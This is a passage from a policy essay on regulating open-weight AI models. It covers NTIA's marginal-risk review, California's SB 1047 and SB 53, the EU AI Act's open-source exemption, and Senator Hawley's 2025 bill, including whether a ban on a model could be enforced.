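2. **Evaluate it.** Officials would track what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. They would also develop better measures than parameter counts and hire people who could interpret them.
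3. **Act if necessary.** If the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits, the government could limit a class of models to hosted access, require a licence before release, or forbid distribution altogether. It could also leave the models alone and work further downstream, for instance by controlling dangerous materials or improving email filters.

An appendix illustrates the last step with a weapon that a model might help someone build. The government's response depends on how much training the builder needs and how hard the materials are to get. If building the weapon takes a doctorate and the suppliers are heavily regulated, the government would do nothing. If a master's degree is enough and a specialist supplier sells the materials without legal restrictions, the government would consider restricting either the models or the materials. If an average adult could build it even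 with heavily regulated materials, the government would restrict the models. NTIA offered these only as examples of how a decision might work.

Much of this scheme's early burden would have fallen on closed developers. NTIA wanted audits of closed models that were more capable than open ones, because they were the best early sign of what open models would soon be able to do. At least until the government reached the third step, this was nearly the opposite of what critics of licensing had feared in 2023.

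### Marginal risk, step by step

NTIA assessed the dangers by marginal risk, and most of those who commented on the question agreed that it should. Kapoor and colleagues had published a method for this in February 2024, based on the way computer-security specialists analyse threats. They tried it on two kinds of misuse, automated searches for software flaws and sexual images of real people made without their consent. The method has six steps:

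1. **Identify the threat.** Say what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and who that would be. A state and a lone hacker have different resources, and one may need a model's help much more than the other.
2. **Establish the existing risk.** Hackers have long had free tools that find flaws, for example by feeding a program malformed input until it breaks. People have long made fake sexual images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 of them using older techniques.
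3. **Establish the existing defences.** Companies protect their systems in layers and pay outsiders who report flaws. A non-profit coordinates the removal of known intimate images across online platforms.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which a malicious user had successfully automated the search for flaws with an open model. For images the evidence was plain, since people had fine-tuned open models to depict particular individuals and then shared the results with others who had no technical skill.
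5. **Ask how easily defences could adapt.** Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. Image generators run on an ordinary laptop or phone, so recalling them is hopeless, but platforms can still remove the versions built for abuse.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The reassuring answer about software flaws assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools, and that more capable models will not upset the balance.

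They concluded that open models added little risk when used to find software flaws but considerable risk when used to make sexual imagery. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps of their method and found six of the studies incomplete, including the discussion of cyberattacks in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They added that an incomplete study may still be right but cannot show on its own that open models increase the risk.

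### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year to break into company accounts, and 2% succeed with existing tools. A new open model would raise the success rate to 3%. It might also attract more criminals, and it might help companies block some attacks.

| Situation | Attempts | Success rate | Successful attacks | Change from no release |
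|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | – |
| Release, nothing else changes | 10,000 | 3% | 300 | +100 |
| Release also brings in more criminals | 15,000 | 3% | 450 | +250 |
| Companies use the model to stop 40% of the attacks that would have succeeded | 15,000 | 1.8% | 270 | +70 |

The marginal risk is the last column multiplied by the average damage per attack. Counting all 450 successful attacks that the model helps with overstates this risk, because 200 would have happened anyway. The one-percentage-point rise in the success rate is also incomplete on its own, because it doesn't account for the new criminals.

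The last row assumes that the whole improvement in defence came from the release, which favours the model more than it may appear. If companies could have got the same improvement from a closed model, there would have been 120 successful attacks without the release (40% fewer than 200), and the release would be responsible for 150 extra attacks instead of 70. Much of the argument about whether open models help defenders depends on this comparison, which is hard to make because nobody can observe what would have happened without the release.

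These calculations are also much easier for common crimes than for rare disasters. A bank can count break-ins, but no comparable record exists of attempts to start an epidemic. For those risks, researchers have to rely on proxies, such as a trial of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work.

### Small steps and a large total

Judging each release only against the previous one can let small increases in risk add up, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the "boiling frog" problem. If the government allowed any release that raised the number of successful attacks by no more than 10% over the previous one, ten releases could raise the number from 200 to about 519. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* finds this problem in OpenAI's release of its open model gpt-oss. OpenAI published the model after judging that it was not substantially more dangerous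 than models already available. Transformer calls that comparison a moving target, and no outsider oversaw it.

NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater for open models than for closed models or other technologies, and greater for future open models than for those already public. It included the comparison with public models because a restriction cannot remove them. That comparison is useful for judging what a restriction would achieve, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous things have become. NTIA itself warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

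One solution is to measure every release against a fixed point in the past. With a limit of 300 successful attacks, the fourth release in the example would pass at about 293 and the fifth would fail at about 322. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes both this approach and the marginal one as ways to set safety thresholds. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, found that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they mean and recommended that they specify it.

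A fixed limit could also block a release for little gain. If a foreign developer has already published a model as capable as the fifth one, holding back an American equivalent gives up its benefits and may prevent hardly any attacks. *marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong post about AI developers in general, replies that "everyone else is doing it" is a bad excuse for endangering people's lives, and that developers should coordinate to avoid unacceptable risks. That seems right as a criticism of developers collectively, but it doesn't tell a single government what to do when coordination has failed. Such a government needs the fixed measurement to tell when the total risk has become intolerable, and the marginal one to tell whether stopping the next release would reduce that risk much or whether the money would be better spent on defences.

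### Evidence that arrives too late

The more serious problem is that most research on what models can do uses models that have already been released. NTIA conceded that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might therefore appear only after its developer had released it.

NTIA's answer was the runway, the time between a closed model gaining a dangerous ability and an open model catching up. If closed models gain the ability first, testers can find it there and the government can act before open models have it. This works only if the runway is longer than the time the government needs to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. NTIA's review took nine months from the order to the report, and produced only a recommendation. A government that waited for a dangerous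 ability to appear before starting a similar review would probably finish too late. To act in time, a government would need tests, thresholds and legal powers ready beforehand, as NTIA recommended.

Defenders of open models answer that uncertainty is no reason to restrict them. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when the evidence meets a minimum level of confidence, the risk outweighs the benefits, and no less burdensome remedy exists. Kapoor and colleagues add that nobody should assume a closed release is safe, because users get past its safeguards too. NTIA also argues that a ban would prevent people from gathering evidence.

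These answers work well for limited harms that show up early, such as somewhat better phishing. When a harm could be enormous the first time it happens, demanding confident evidence comes close to requiring that the harm happen first, so the required confidence should fall as the possible damage rises. Kapoor and colleagues do not claim that their method settles this. It leaves out risks that nobody has thought of and does not weigh the benefits of a release against its dangers.

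Some open developers accept part of the criticism. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the GLM developer Z.ai, calls for pre-release tests to flag open models at a lower level of ability than closed ones, because the developer gives up control at release. It also notes that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify, so the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced attackers.

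### After the order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the order's requirement that companies report on their largest models, but it did not undo the review, because NTIA had already delivered its report.

In July 2025 the administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which is more supportive of open models than NTIA was. It says open models help start-ups avoid dependence on a closed provider, let businesses and governments keep sensitive data in-house, and could become global standards. It leaves developers to decide whether to publish their models and calls for a supportive environment, including better access to computing power for start-ups and academics. It assigns NTIA to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. The plan also keeps some testing, asking CAISI to evaluate frontier systems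 for national-security risks and to assess foreign rivals' systems.

Under another executive order, signed in 2026, developers may volunteer their models for government review 30 days before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The National Security Agency and two other agencies are to build a classified benchmark for determining which models qualify, and the order cannot be used as authority for mandatory licensing. An earlier draft would have asked for up to 90 days' access, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Trump Signs AI Model Executive Order*. Hess reported that American open-weight models are exempt.

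Different organizations do parts of the work NTIA proposed. CAISI tests individual open models, including the Chinese model GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI, a private research institute, estimates how far open models trail closed ones. No agency is publicly known to keep the risk files NTIA described, with thresholds and responses agreed in advance. The voluntary reviews of closed models could give the early warning NTIA wanted if an agency used the results to estimate when open models would gain the same abilities and prepared a response before then.

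## California's SB 1047 and the EU AI Act

By the time NTIA advised the federal government in July 2024 not to restrict open weights, the European Union had adopted its AI Act and the California Senate had passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1. Both texts put duties on the developers of the largest models, so legislators had to specify what duties a developer has after releasing a model openly.

The governor of California vetoed SB 1047 that September. Lawmakers had already revised the bill several times in response to complaints from open developers, and the changes show which complaints they could resolve through better drafting.

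### Thresholds and duties in SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June analysis for legislators, put the operations threshold at roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model. In July Meta released the largest version of Llama 3.1, then by far the strongest open-weight model. According to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, its training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the bill would not have covered it, though Meta's next generation might well have exceeded the threshold.

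Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; similar losses from a model acting with little human oversight; or other harm of comparable severity. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year.

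The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence. Even the developer of the cheapest covered model would therefore have risked a fine of about $10 million, plus damages.

### Copies outside the developer's control

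Most of these duties extended to "covered model derivatives", which included copies that somebody else had altered. This worried open developers more than anything else in the bill. Under the wording in force before August 2024, their reasoning went like this:

1. A developer trains a model above the threshold and teaches it to refuse dangerous requests.
2. It publishes the weights, and a stranger fine-tunes the refusals away.
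3. The altered copy counts as a derivative. The original developer stays responsible for it unless the stranger has put in at least 3 × 10^25 operations of further training.
4. The developer must have a protocol that gives "reasonable assurance" that neither the model nor its derivatives pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
5. It cannot know who will alter the model or how, so it cannot honestly give that assurance. Its lawyers advise it to keep the weights private.

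The committee's analysts doubted that a developer could meet the duty in the third step. They cited a leaked and possibly unreliable figure of 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text) for the training of GPT-4. They also cited OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, which is about one part in 65 million of that training figure. The bill nevertheless held the original developer responsible for fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the computing power needed to train a model just over the threshold.

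Mozilla (2024), writing with Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI, repeated Howard's argument about general-purpose tools, using the example of a word processor used to type a ransom note. The comparison is a little unfair, since the bill was about mass casualties and attacks causing $500 million in damage, and a word processor poses no serious risk of either. Understanding AI gave a better example, a truck that someone turns into a bomb. A future open model might well contribute to a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage and also prevent many others. It was unclear whether a court would let the developer count the prevented attacks when arguing that the risk had been reasonable.

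Some supporters accepted that the bill might stop companies from releasing models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz told Understanding AI that if it did stop a release, that was a sign that someone should have stopped it. He would be right about a model that could help kill thousands of people, but his argument is weaker for less dangerous models.

The shutdown duty also caused alarm. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* pointed out that a developer has no control over a model once a third party has downloaded it. The early text confined the duty to computers in the custody of the developer or the operator of a computing cluster, but an exception for certain licences made this limit hard to follow. The committee rewrote the definition in June and assured open-source users that the models they downloaded would contain no kill switch. The new wording still listed "a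 covered model" without saying whose copy it meant, and the final version fixed this by specifying a model controlled by the developer.

In an August letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, still warned that kill switches would destroy the businesses built around AI models. She also cited NTIA's advice against restrictions. Her point about kill switches applies better to closed models than to open ones, because users of open models have their own copies.

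### What the amendments changed

Wiener announced a large set of amendments in mid-August 2024. Calvin described them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The table compares the final text with the earlier text.

| Provision | Before the amendments | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer owes | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
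| When someone who fine-tunes a covered model takes on its duties | At 3 × 10^25 operations | At 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million |
| Link between model and harm | The model caused or enabled it | The model caused or "materially enabled" it |
| Fines on developers | Possible without any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| False statements to the state | Perjury | No new criminal liability |
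| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, overseen by a nine-member board |

These changes removed nearly all the danger for start-ups that build on other people's models. At the price used earlier for the cost of a licence, 7.2 × 10^17 operations per dollar, fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $42 million. No agency could change the $10 million floor, so it would have mattered later, as computing became cheaper or if officials lowered the number of operations. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had told Wiener on 2 August that the law would cover anyone who modified a covered model in any way. This appears to misread the bill even before the amendments, since its duties fell on "developers". Under the June text, someone who fine-tuned a model became a developer only if they used a great deal of computing.

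The original developer gained less, but still a good deal. Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, does not require a guarantee. The words "materially enabled" also made liability depend on something close to marginal risk. Calvin explains that if a criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the developer of the model he used would not be liable.

The ban on releasing a model still applied if a derivative posed an unreasonable risk. Wiener had said, according to Transformer's *Wiener*, that developers would not be liable once someone else had significantly fine-tuned their model. The final text protected them only if that fine-tuning exceeded the threshold, and removing a model's refusals takes only a tiny fraction of that amount.

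Read literally, the final wording counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which excludes the cheap alterations that people feared most. This was probably a drafting mistake, and a developer would have been unwise to rely on it. A court could still have found that the original model materially enabled the harm, and the safety protocol had to deal with later modifications.

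Open developers also had reason to worry about how a court would judge whether they had taken reasonable care. The court could compare a developer's safety protocol with those of developers with similarly powerful models. Open developers cannot monitor their users or cut them off, as closed developers can, so an open developer's protocol might have looked worse however carefully it tested its model.

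MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) reported that open-source companies were still anxious about liability after the legislature passed the bill. They had little to fear over models that tests showed to be harmless. As its sponsors intended, the bill would have made it very hard to publish a model that gave real help with a biological weapon. Where tests gave no clear answer, a cautious legal department might well have decided against publishing models that the bill would have allowed.

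### Closed developers against the bill

The bill divided the industry in a way that the charge of regulatory capture does not predict. 

CalMatters (2024) listed Google, Meta, OpenAI, the start-up incubator Y Combinator and the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li among SB 1047's opponents. Its supporters included Elon Musk, former OpenAI employees and Anthropic. The Nation (2024) had written on 15 August that no major AI company supported the bill. Anthropic supported it only after Wiener adopted several changes the company had requested. A closed developer therefore did influence the text, and the changes made the bill less strict for open and closed developers alike.

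A Meta executive complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" in a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Start-ups feared that Meta might close its open models to avoid liability and leave them with nothing to build on, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) urged a "no" vote even after the amendments and called for a national approach.

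OpenAI (2024) also wanted federal rules. It argued that weapons risks are a matter of national security, that a patchwork of state laws would drive engineers out of California, and that balancing open and closed models involves export controls and investment rules that only the federal government can manage. Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter did not criticise a single provision of his bill (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). The blog post *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* asked whether OpenAI would support an identical federal law, and whether people who had said the bill would give OpenAI a monopoly would now retract that claim.

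OpenAI and Google campaigned against SB 1047, so they probably did not expect it to bring them more business than it cost. Altman had supported licensing in 2023, but that support did not extend to the binding duties California proposed a year later. This counts against the claim that incumbents want regulation in general.

Companies' lobbying is weaker evidence about what the bill would have done. A law can cost a closed developer $10 million but take away an open rival's entire method of distribution. The closed developer may then dislike the law and still end up in a stronger position. Two arguments about the bill's effects do not depend on who lobbied for what. Andreessen Horowitz argued that large companies have "armies of lawyers" to handle compliance, while start-ups must hire expensive outside counsel. *Understanding AI* argued that if training costs rose past $100 million but stayed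 low enough for Meta to keep giving its models away, the bill could split the market into strong proprietary models and much weaker open ones.

The cost threshold could also have undermined the bill. The R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* noted that computing gets cheaper so quickly that a competitor might train a similar model six months later and face no regulation. The letter still predicted that open models near the frontier would gradually be phased out. Both effects were possible, but falling costs would have limited the phase-out, because open developers could have caught up once training a similar model cost less than $100 million.

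### The veto and SB 53

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and computing power and ignored how people used them. He argued that a small specialised model might prove as dangerous as a large one, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He added that it would impose strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model, without considering whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data.

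Newsom did not mention open models in his veto message. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. Open developers who welcomed the veto still had reason to be uneasy about his argument that small models could also be dangerous, since a law covering dangerous small models would apply to many more developers than SB 1047 would have.

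Wiener followed SB 1047 with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It keeps the earlier bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, protection for whistleblowers, reports of serious safety incidents and plans for a public computing cluster. The largest developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. SB 53 drops the shutdown duty, the compulsory audits and the ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports*, an article published before the bill became law, noted that it no longer made developers liable for harm caused by their models and aimed to spare start-ups and researchers who use open models.

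A developer of open models can do everything SB 53 requires. It can write down its safety policy, publish its test results and report incidents it hears about without controlling anyone's copy of the model. The law gives the state this information but doesn't give it the power to stop a dangerous release.

The heavier duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold. If compliance cost $2 million a year, as in the earlier licensing example, it would take at most 0.4% of the revenue of a company above the threshold, whereas a flat rule would have taken a fifth of a small developer's budget. A revenue test also protects a small laboratory that trains a very large model. But a company with billions from investors and hardly any sales could train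 a dangerous model and still avoid the heavier duties.

### The European exemption for open models

The EU AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models, meaning those that can perform a wide range of tasks. Under guidelines that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in July 2025, a model normally counts as one if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Since August 2025 the developer of a new model of this kind has had to:

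- keep technical documentation for regulators,
- give companies that build on the model the information they need,
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and
- publish a summary of the training content.

The first two duties don't apply to free and open-source models. Developers of these models who are based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. The copyright policy and the summary are still required, which makes sense because publishing a model's weights reveals very little about its training data.

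To qualify for the Act's open-source exemption, a developer must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The Act does not require developers to publish the training data or the full code, so in this respect it is looser than the Open Source Initiative's definition. Its rules on licences and charging are stricter than the everyday meaning of "open-source". The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require very large users to seek separate permission. Meta's Llama licence requires such permission from companies whose products have more than 700 million monthly users, so Llama is open-weight but would not count as open-source under the Act. A developer that charges for access to the model also loses the exemption.

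### Why the exemption stops at systemic risk

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could therefore cause large-scale damage. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Act sets no minimum training cost. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model lacks such abilities despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it based on other evidence of systemic risk, such as the model's market reach.

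Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Openness is a poor reason to waive these duties, because publishing a model's weights can replace some of the documentation a regulator would want but doesn't make a harmful model less harmful. According to the Act's preamble, early notice is especially valuable for open models because compliance may be harder to enforce after release.

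Some of these duties are hard to apply to open models. A developer can protect its weights from theft only until it publishes them, and it will learn of few incidents that happen on other people's machines. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, acknowledges this. According to Özcan and colleagues, it encourages open developers to focus on building in safeguards before release, documenting their models clearly and telling users about the risks.

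The EU AI Act applies at a lower level of computing power than SB 1047 and requires more paperwork, but it gives developers more freedom to publish their models. They don't need any authority's approval before a release. They must make a serious effort to find and reduce the risks, and if a model is dangerous enough, that effort might lead them to conclude that they should keep the weights private.

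### Mistral and the drafting of the Act

The French company Mistral, an open-weight developer, helped to shape these rules. In 2023, while the EU's institutions were negotiating the final text, it lobbied against binding duties on the models themselves. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate how people use AI, not the underlying models. Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, was an adviser to the company and a shareholder. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper proposing that developers of such models regulate themselves through codes of conduct.

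Mistral got only part of what it wanted from the December 2023 compromise, which kept binding duties for the most capable models but gave open models below that level their exemption. In February 2024 the company announced a partnership with Microsoft and a new flagship model, Mistral Large, whose weights it did not release. Some members of the European Parliament felt it had misled them by presenting itself as an independent European champion of open models.

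Mistral had access to ministers and sought rules that suited its business, which is what critics of licensing accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of doing. Concern about regulatory capture should therefore cover exemptions as well as burdens. Mistral has since committed to the Code of Practice, according to a report cited by Özcan and colleagues.

### What the Commission can do to published weights

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

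The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the weights are already public, the order cannot remove existing copies, so it is most useful for limiting further distribution and influencing what the developer publishes next. This is a good reason for the Commission to examine open models before release.

### When modifying a model brings duties

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become its "provider", the Act's term for the party that owes these duties. The Commission's guidelines say this normally happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. California's bill would have set the threshold at a fixed number of operations, so the same start-up could have taken on duties under one but not the other.

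Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, and a start-up fine-tunes it. Training the original model cost about $42 million at the earlier price of computing.

| Question | SB 1047 as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Does the original developer have duties? | No, because the model is below 10^26 operations and $100 million | Yes, because it is above 10^25 operations and presumed to pose systemic risk |
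| Does the start-up have duties after spending $14,000 on fine-tuning (10^22 operations)? | No | No duties as a model provider |
| Does it have them after spending $20 million (1.4 × 10^25 operations)? | No, because the original is not a covered model | Yes, because it has passed a third of the original, or 10^25 operations |

SB 1047 would not have applied to anyone in this example. Even if officials had lowered the threshold for computing operations, the model would still have cost less than the bill's $100 million threshold to train. The EU AI Act places the obligations for the model on its original developer, so an ordinary start-up would only have to follow any rules that apply to its finished product, such as a system for screening job applicants.

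The comparison changes if the original model took 3 × 10^26 operations and cost about $420 million. Under SB 1047, the start-up would have become a developer with its own duties after spending about $42 million on fine-tuning, while the European guidelines would not cover it until it had spent about $140 million. But the original developer would have had to consider the $14,000 version before publishing its model, because it could have faced a lawsuit in California if someone used that version to cause a catastrophe.

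Either way, a start-up's main worry would be that the developer stops publishing. It could also be harmed if the developer keeps publishing but excludes Europe. Andreessen Horowitz noted in 2024 that Apple and Meta had already decided to withhold some AI models from their European products. If a developer clearly rules out European use, the Commission's guidelines treat whoever builds the model into a product for the European market as the model's provider. A start-up that did this, assuming the licence allowed it, could then have to meet all the obligations that the original developer had avoided.

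## Senator Hawley's 2025 bill and whether a ban can be enforced

California and the European Union wrote their rules mainly for developers. Such rules are hard to enforce against a foreign developer who gives a model away and wants nothing from the country that objects. In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that Gupta and Reddie (2025) judged comparable to OpenAI's closed reasoning model o1 in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*. On 29 January Josh Hawley, who in 2023 had wanted licences for generative AI, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* in the Senate. His office's announcement, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, called DeepSeek a "data-harvesting, low-cost AI model" that had sent American technology stocks plummeting.

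The bill contains four prohibitions. For imports and exports it borrows the penalties for export-control violations from the U.S. Code.

| Prohibition | Whom it binds | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Importing AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China | Anyone | If wilful, a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison; otherwise a civil fine of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction |
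| Exporting such technology or intellectual property to China | Anyone | The same |
| Doing AI research in China or with Chinese companies, universities or state bodies, or passing research information directly to or from them | US persons and organisations | $100 million for an organisation, $1 million for an individual, and the loss of federal contracts, licences and grants |
| Investing in or lending to Chinese AI companies linked to the military, surveillance or human rights abuses | US persons and organisations | The penalties for breaking emergency economic sanctions |

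The import and export bans would start 180 days after the bill became law, and the Commerce Department would have 90 days to write the detailed regulations.

The bill's definition of artificial intelligence includes any software or process that uses computation to determine outcomes, collect data or interact with people. Gupta and Reddie say this covers all software. They point out that Chinese engineers have contributed code to PyTorch and NumPy, free libraries that most AI developers use, and say ChatGPT undoubtedly depends on both. Read literally, the import ban would therefore have applied to OpenAI as well as to people who download R1.

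Gupta and Reddie predicted that the bill would not pass without heavy changes. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) lists no amendments. By August 2026 it had no cosponsors and had not come to a vote, according to PolicyRisk. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Would it have covered a download?

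TechInformed (2025) reported that the bill would ban Americans from downloading models such as R1, with up to 20 years in prison and fines of $1 million for individuals and $100 million for companies. But the $100 million fine is for violating the research ban. It might apply to a company that took the weights directly from DeepSeek if a court decided that weights were "information relating to research", though that would be a strained reading.

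The report is probably right that the import ban was meant to cover downloads, since R1 comes from China and the bill's definition of technology includes software. But the text doesn't settle it, because the bill defines "export" and never defines "importation". If an American copies the file from a server in China, it crosses the border and "importation" fits well enough. If a repository already keeps a copy on a server in Virginia, the American is moving a file from one US computer to another, and the importer, if there is one, is whoever put it there.

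A ban on imports does not necessarily cover downloads. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a trade law against importing infringing "articles" did not cover digital files sent over the internet. Hawley's phrase "technology or intellectual property" is broader than "articles", so a court would find it harder to exclude downloads. The Commerce Department could also have stated in its regulations that the ban covered them.

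The import ban also does not cover possessing or using a model. Anyone who downloaded R1 during the first 180 days could apparently have kept running it, so a careful company would have used that time to download the models it might need.

American open developers had more to fear from the export ban. Gupta and Reddie argue that if a US researcher publishes an AI codebase and a Chinese company downloads it, the researcher has made an export. Weights would raise the same problem, since whoever publishes them cannot choose who downloads them. They add that large corporations might be able to afford systems to control who downloads their work, while start-ups, academics and independent researchers could not. A bill aimed at Chinese models would have made it legally dangerous to publish American ones, so the fear that a ban would favour large closed developers fits this part of the bill.

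### From the developer to a private computer

Better drafting could fix many of these faults. Suppose Congress passed a clear ban on a particular Chinese model, including downloads and use, after the developer had published it.

American law could do very little to the developer. The government can restrict chips to make the next model harder to train, and in November 2026 it extended those restrictions to data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, though WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether existing law allows all of this. These restrictions don't affect weights that are already public.

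China's own government could stop a release before it happens. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that on 16 October 2026 the government proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to its list of controlled exports, and immediately required companies to register such exports. Licensing a technology abroad triggers registration. An open-weight release might count because it offers a licence to the whole world, but ChinaTalk says it is unclear what would make an AI model an export.

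A repository is much easier for American law to reach. The government could order Hugging Face to delete the model, and most people who looked for it there would not find it, but copies would survive on foreign sites and file-sharing networks, as LLaMA's did. The repository would also have to decide what to do about altered versions. Alibaba's Qwen models are the base of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A computer can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, but changing one weight changes the fingerprint, so someone would have to decide how much retraining a Chinese model needs before it counts as American.

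Cloud companies could easily stop offering the banned model as a service, but they would find it harder to police customers who rent a bare machine and load their own files. A law could make hosts question these customers. The US export rule of January 2025 on AI did something similar for training. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) shows that the rule told cloud companies they should ask certain foreign customers who trained the most advanced models on their machines whether they meant to export the weights. A host that ignored this warning risked aiding a violation. Customers can still lie or rent from a host abroad.

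An ordinary business would probably obey a ban even if nobody was checking. It has auditors, insurers and employees who might report it, and the savings from a slightly cheaper model would be small compared with the cost of a prosecution. Some businesses would still use banned models through foreign subsidiaries, or in software from a supplier who doesn't mention which model it uses.

The ban would be nearly unenforceable on private computers, since police would need a reason to search them. But the largest models don't fit on a private computer. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even heavily compressed to half a byte each, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, about 58 times the memory of a 24-gigabyte gaming card. At the same compression, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 4 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. Enforcement at hosts would therefore work best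 against the largest models, which at any given time include most of the strongest ones, and would have little effect on small ones.

### Who would stop using a banned model

Tony Peng, who reports on AI, says a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, because bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. The philosopher and technology-policy scholar Mark MacCarthy quotes Peng in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) and compares his claim to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments ban guns despite this argument, and MacCarthy thinks the public is much safer for it. They also ban copyright infringement and child pornography, although some people still break these laws. He thinks an outlawed model would go underground like stolen credit cards, becoming unattractive to ordinary companies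 and users, and might not be easy for criminals to get.

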